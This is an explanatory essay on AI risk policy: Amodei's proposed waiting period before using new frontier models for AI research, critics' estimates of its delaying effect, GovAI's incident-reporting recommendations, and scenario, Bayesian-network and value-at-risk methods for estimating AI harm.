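Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on this argument. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still opposes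 a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Like a leverage ratio, the rule requires no estimate of risk, although somebody has to decide which models are significantly more capable. It also becomes stricter automatically as development speeds up. A 60-day wait covers a third of the time between models if a company trains a new frontier model every six months, and two-thirds if AI help cuts that interval to three months.

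Most critics of the waiting period consider it too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate its effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
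| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days' wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 days' wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Both analyses use the same project's work, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The estimates may also be too high, because Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but a company might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

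Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Like a cap on the face value of UBS's tranches, this would need no estimate of the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would stop altogether, and compares the plan to driving through thick fog near a canyon at 85 kilometers an hour instead of 90.

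Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. That interpretation is reasonable, and such pressure is the usual argument for a law that binds every developer. The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's model estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but the better security may matter more than the delay. Amodei says that no incident prompted the postponement. If so, the company became more careful without a bad recent record.

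Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks even the standard Anthropic sets for itself is far too low. Liability alone would be a poor substitute for limits set in advance, because courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

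### Better records of what went wrong

GovAI proposes improving the record of past incidents instead of replacing it. Its September 2026 policy brief makes seven recommendations. Companies should have to report near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use as well as those that affect customers. Independent investigators should examine the serious ones. Developers should make it easier to trace an agent to its owner and should keep specified data. Governments should try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone should check that the fix is made and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

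These rules would have made a difference in 2026, when Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it and the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Reporting rules reduce the lag between the first sign of trouble and the moment someone outside the company learns of it, but they do not tighten safeguards by themselves. They can also reveal a new kind of danger before it does much harm, but only if it causes near misses first. The legal protection is probably the most contentious recommendation, because a victim may see it as a way for companies to escape responsibility. But the experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also favored it, arguing that companies otherwise have strong reasons to keep quiet.

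### Scenarios and expert estimates

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object to relying on capability alone. In their view, a model's abilities are a source of risk, but the risk also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and what defenses are in place. They want developers to set out, step by step, each path from a dangerous ability to actual harm, then estimate how likely and how harmful each path is. Regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance.

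Jackson and colleagues describe how this works for hacking. Analysts begin with past data on attacks without AI. They then ask experts how a model's test results should change the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. For example, with invented figures:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 4 | 6 |
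| Chance of success | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $216 million |

No factor more than doubles, but together they multiply the expected damage by 5.4. The experts give ranges rather than single numbers, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times to find how uncertain the total is.

Analysts can use this method for a harm that has never happened, but nobody can check the answer. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. The baseline is also getting harder to establish, because attackers increasingly use AI and there may soon be few attacks without it. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task when they have access to an AI system.

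Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 50 percent chance of managing each. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a system that manages one step always manages the others, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Rating agencies faced the same problem with mortgage defaults before 2008. Jackson and colleagues think that abilities probably do rise together, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it. But to include these links, an analyst has to estimate one for each pair of quantities, which means 10 estimates for five quantities and 45 for ten.

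The 22 experts at the workshop doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor. They also warned that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total may be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help a government choose between two defenses, but it can't show that a system is safe. The experts generally wanted analysts to update their models not only on fixed dates but whenever the evidence changed substantially, such as when a much more capable AI system appeared. That would avoid one fault of VaR before 2008, when some banks updated their market data only once a quarter.

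Another version uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can combine test results, incidents and expert opinion to estimate whether the risk has crossed a threshold at which a government should act. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent feedback, such as when a low risk estimate leads people to give a model more access, which then raises the risk.

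### Applying VaR itself to AI

These simulations come close to a value at risk (VaR) measure for AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that harm from a system will exceed a given amount within a given time. With VaR, a bank does the reverse, choosing the probability and calculating the loss.

Suppose analysts simulate 10,000 possible years of damage from an AI system. If damage exceeds $1 billion in 30 of those years, the estimated chance of damage above $1 billion is 0.3 percent a year. The one-year VaR at the 1 percent level is the damage in the 101st-worst year. Analysts can calculate both figures without a lookback window, so a year with few incidents would lower them only if the analysts let it influence their assumptions.

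Even if every assumption were right, the 1 percent VaR would be a bad basis for safety rules because it ignores how severe the 100 worst years are. This flaw is partly excusable for a bank, because its shareholders and creditors bear the first losses and a central bank may step in after that. For AI, the rare and extreme years are the main reason to want a limit. Expected damage would include those years, at least if the analysts had imagined them. A regulator who wanted a single number would therefore do better to use expected damage, or the average of the worst years, and to keep a simple cap in case the number is wrong.
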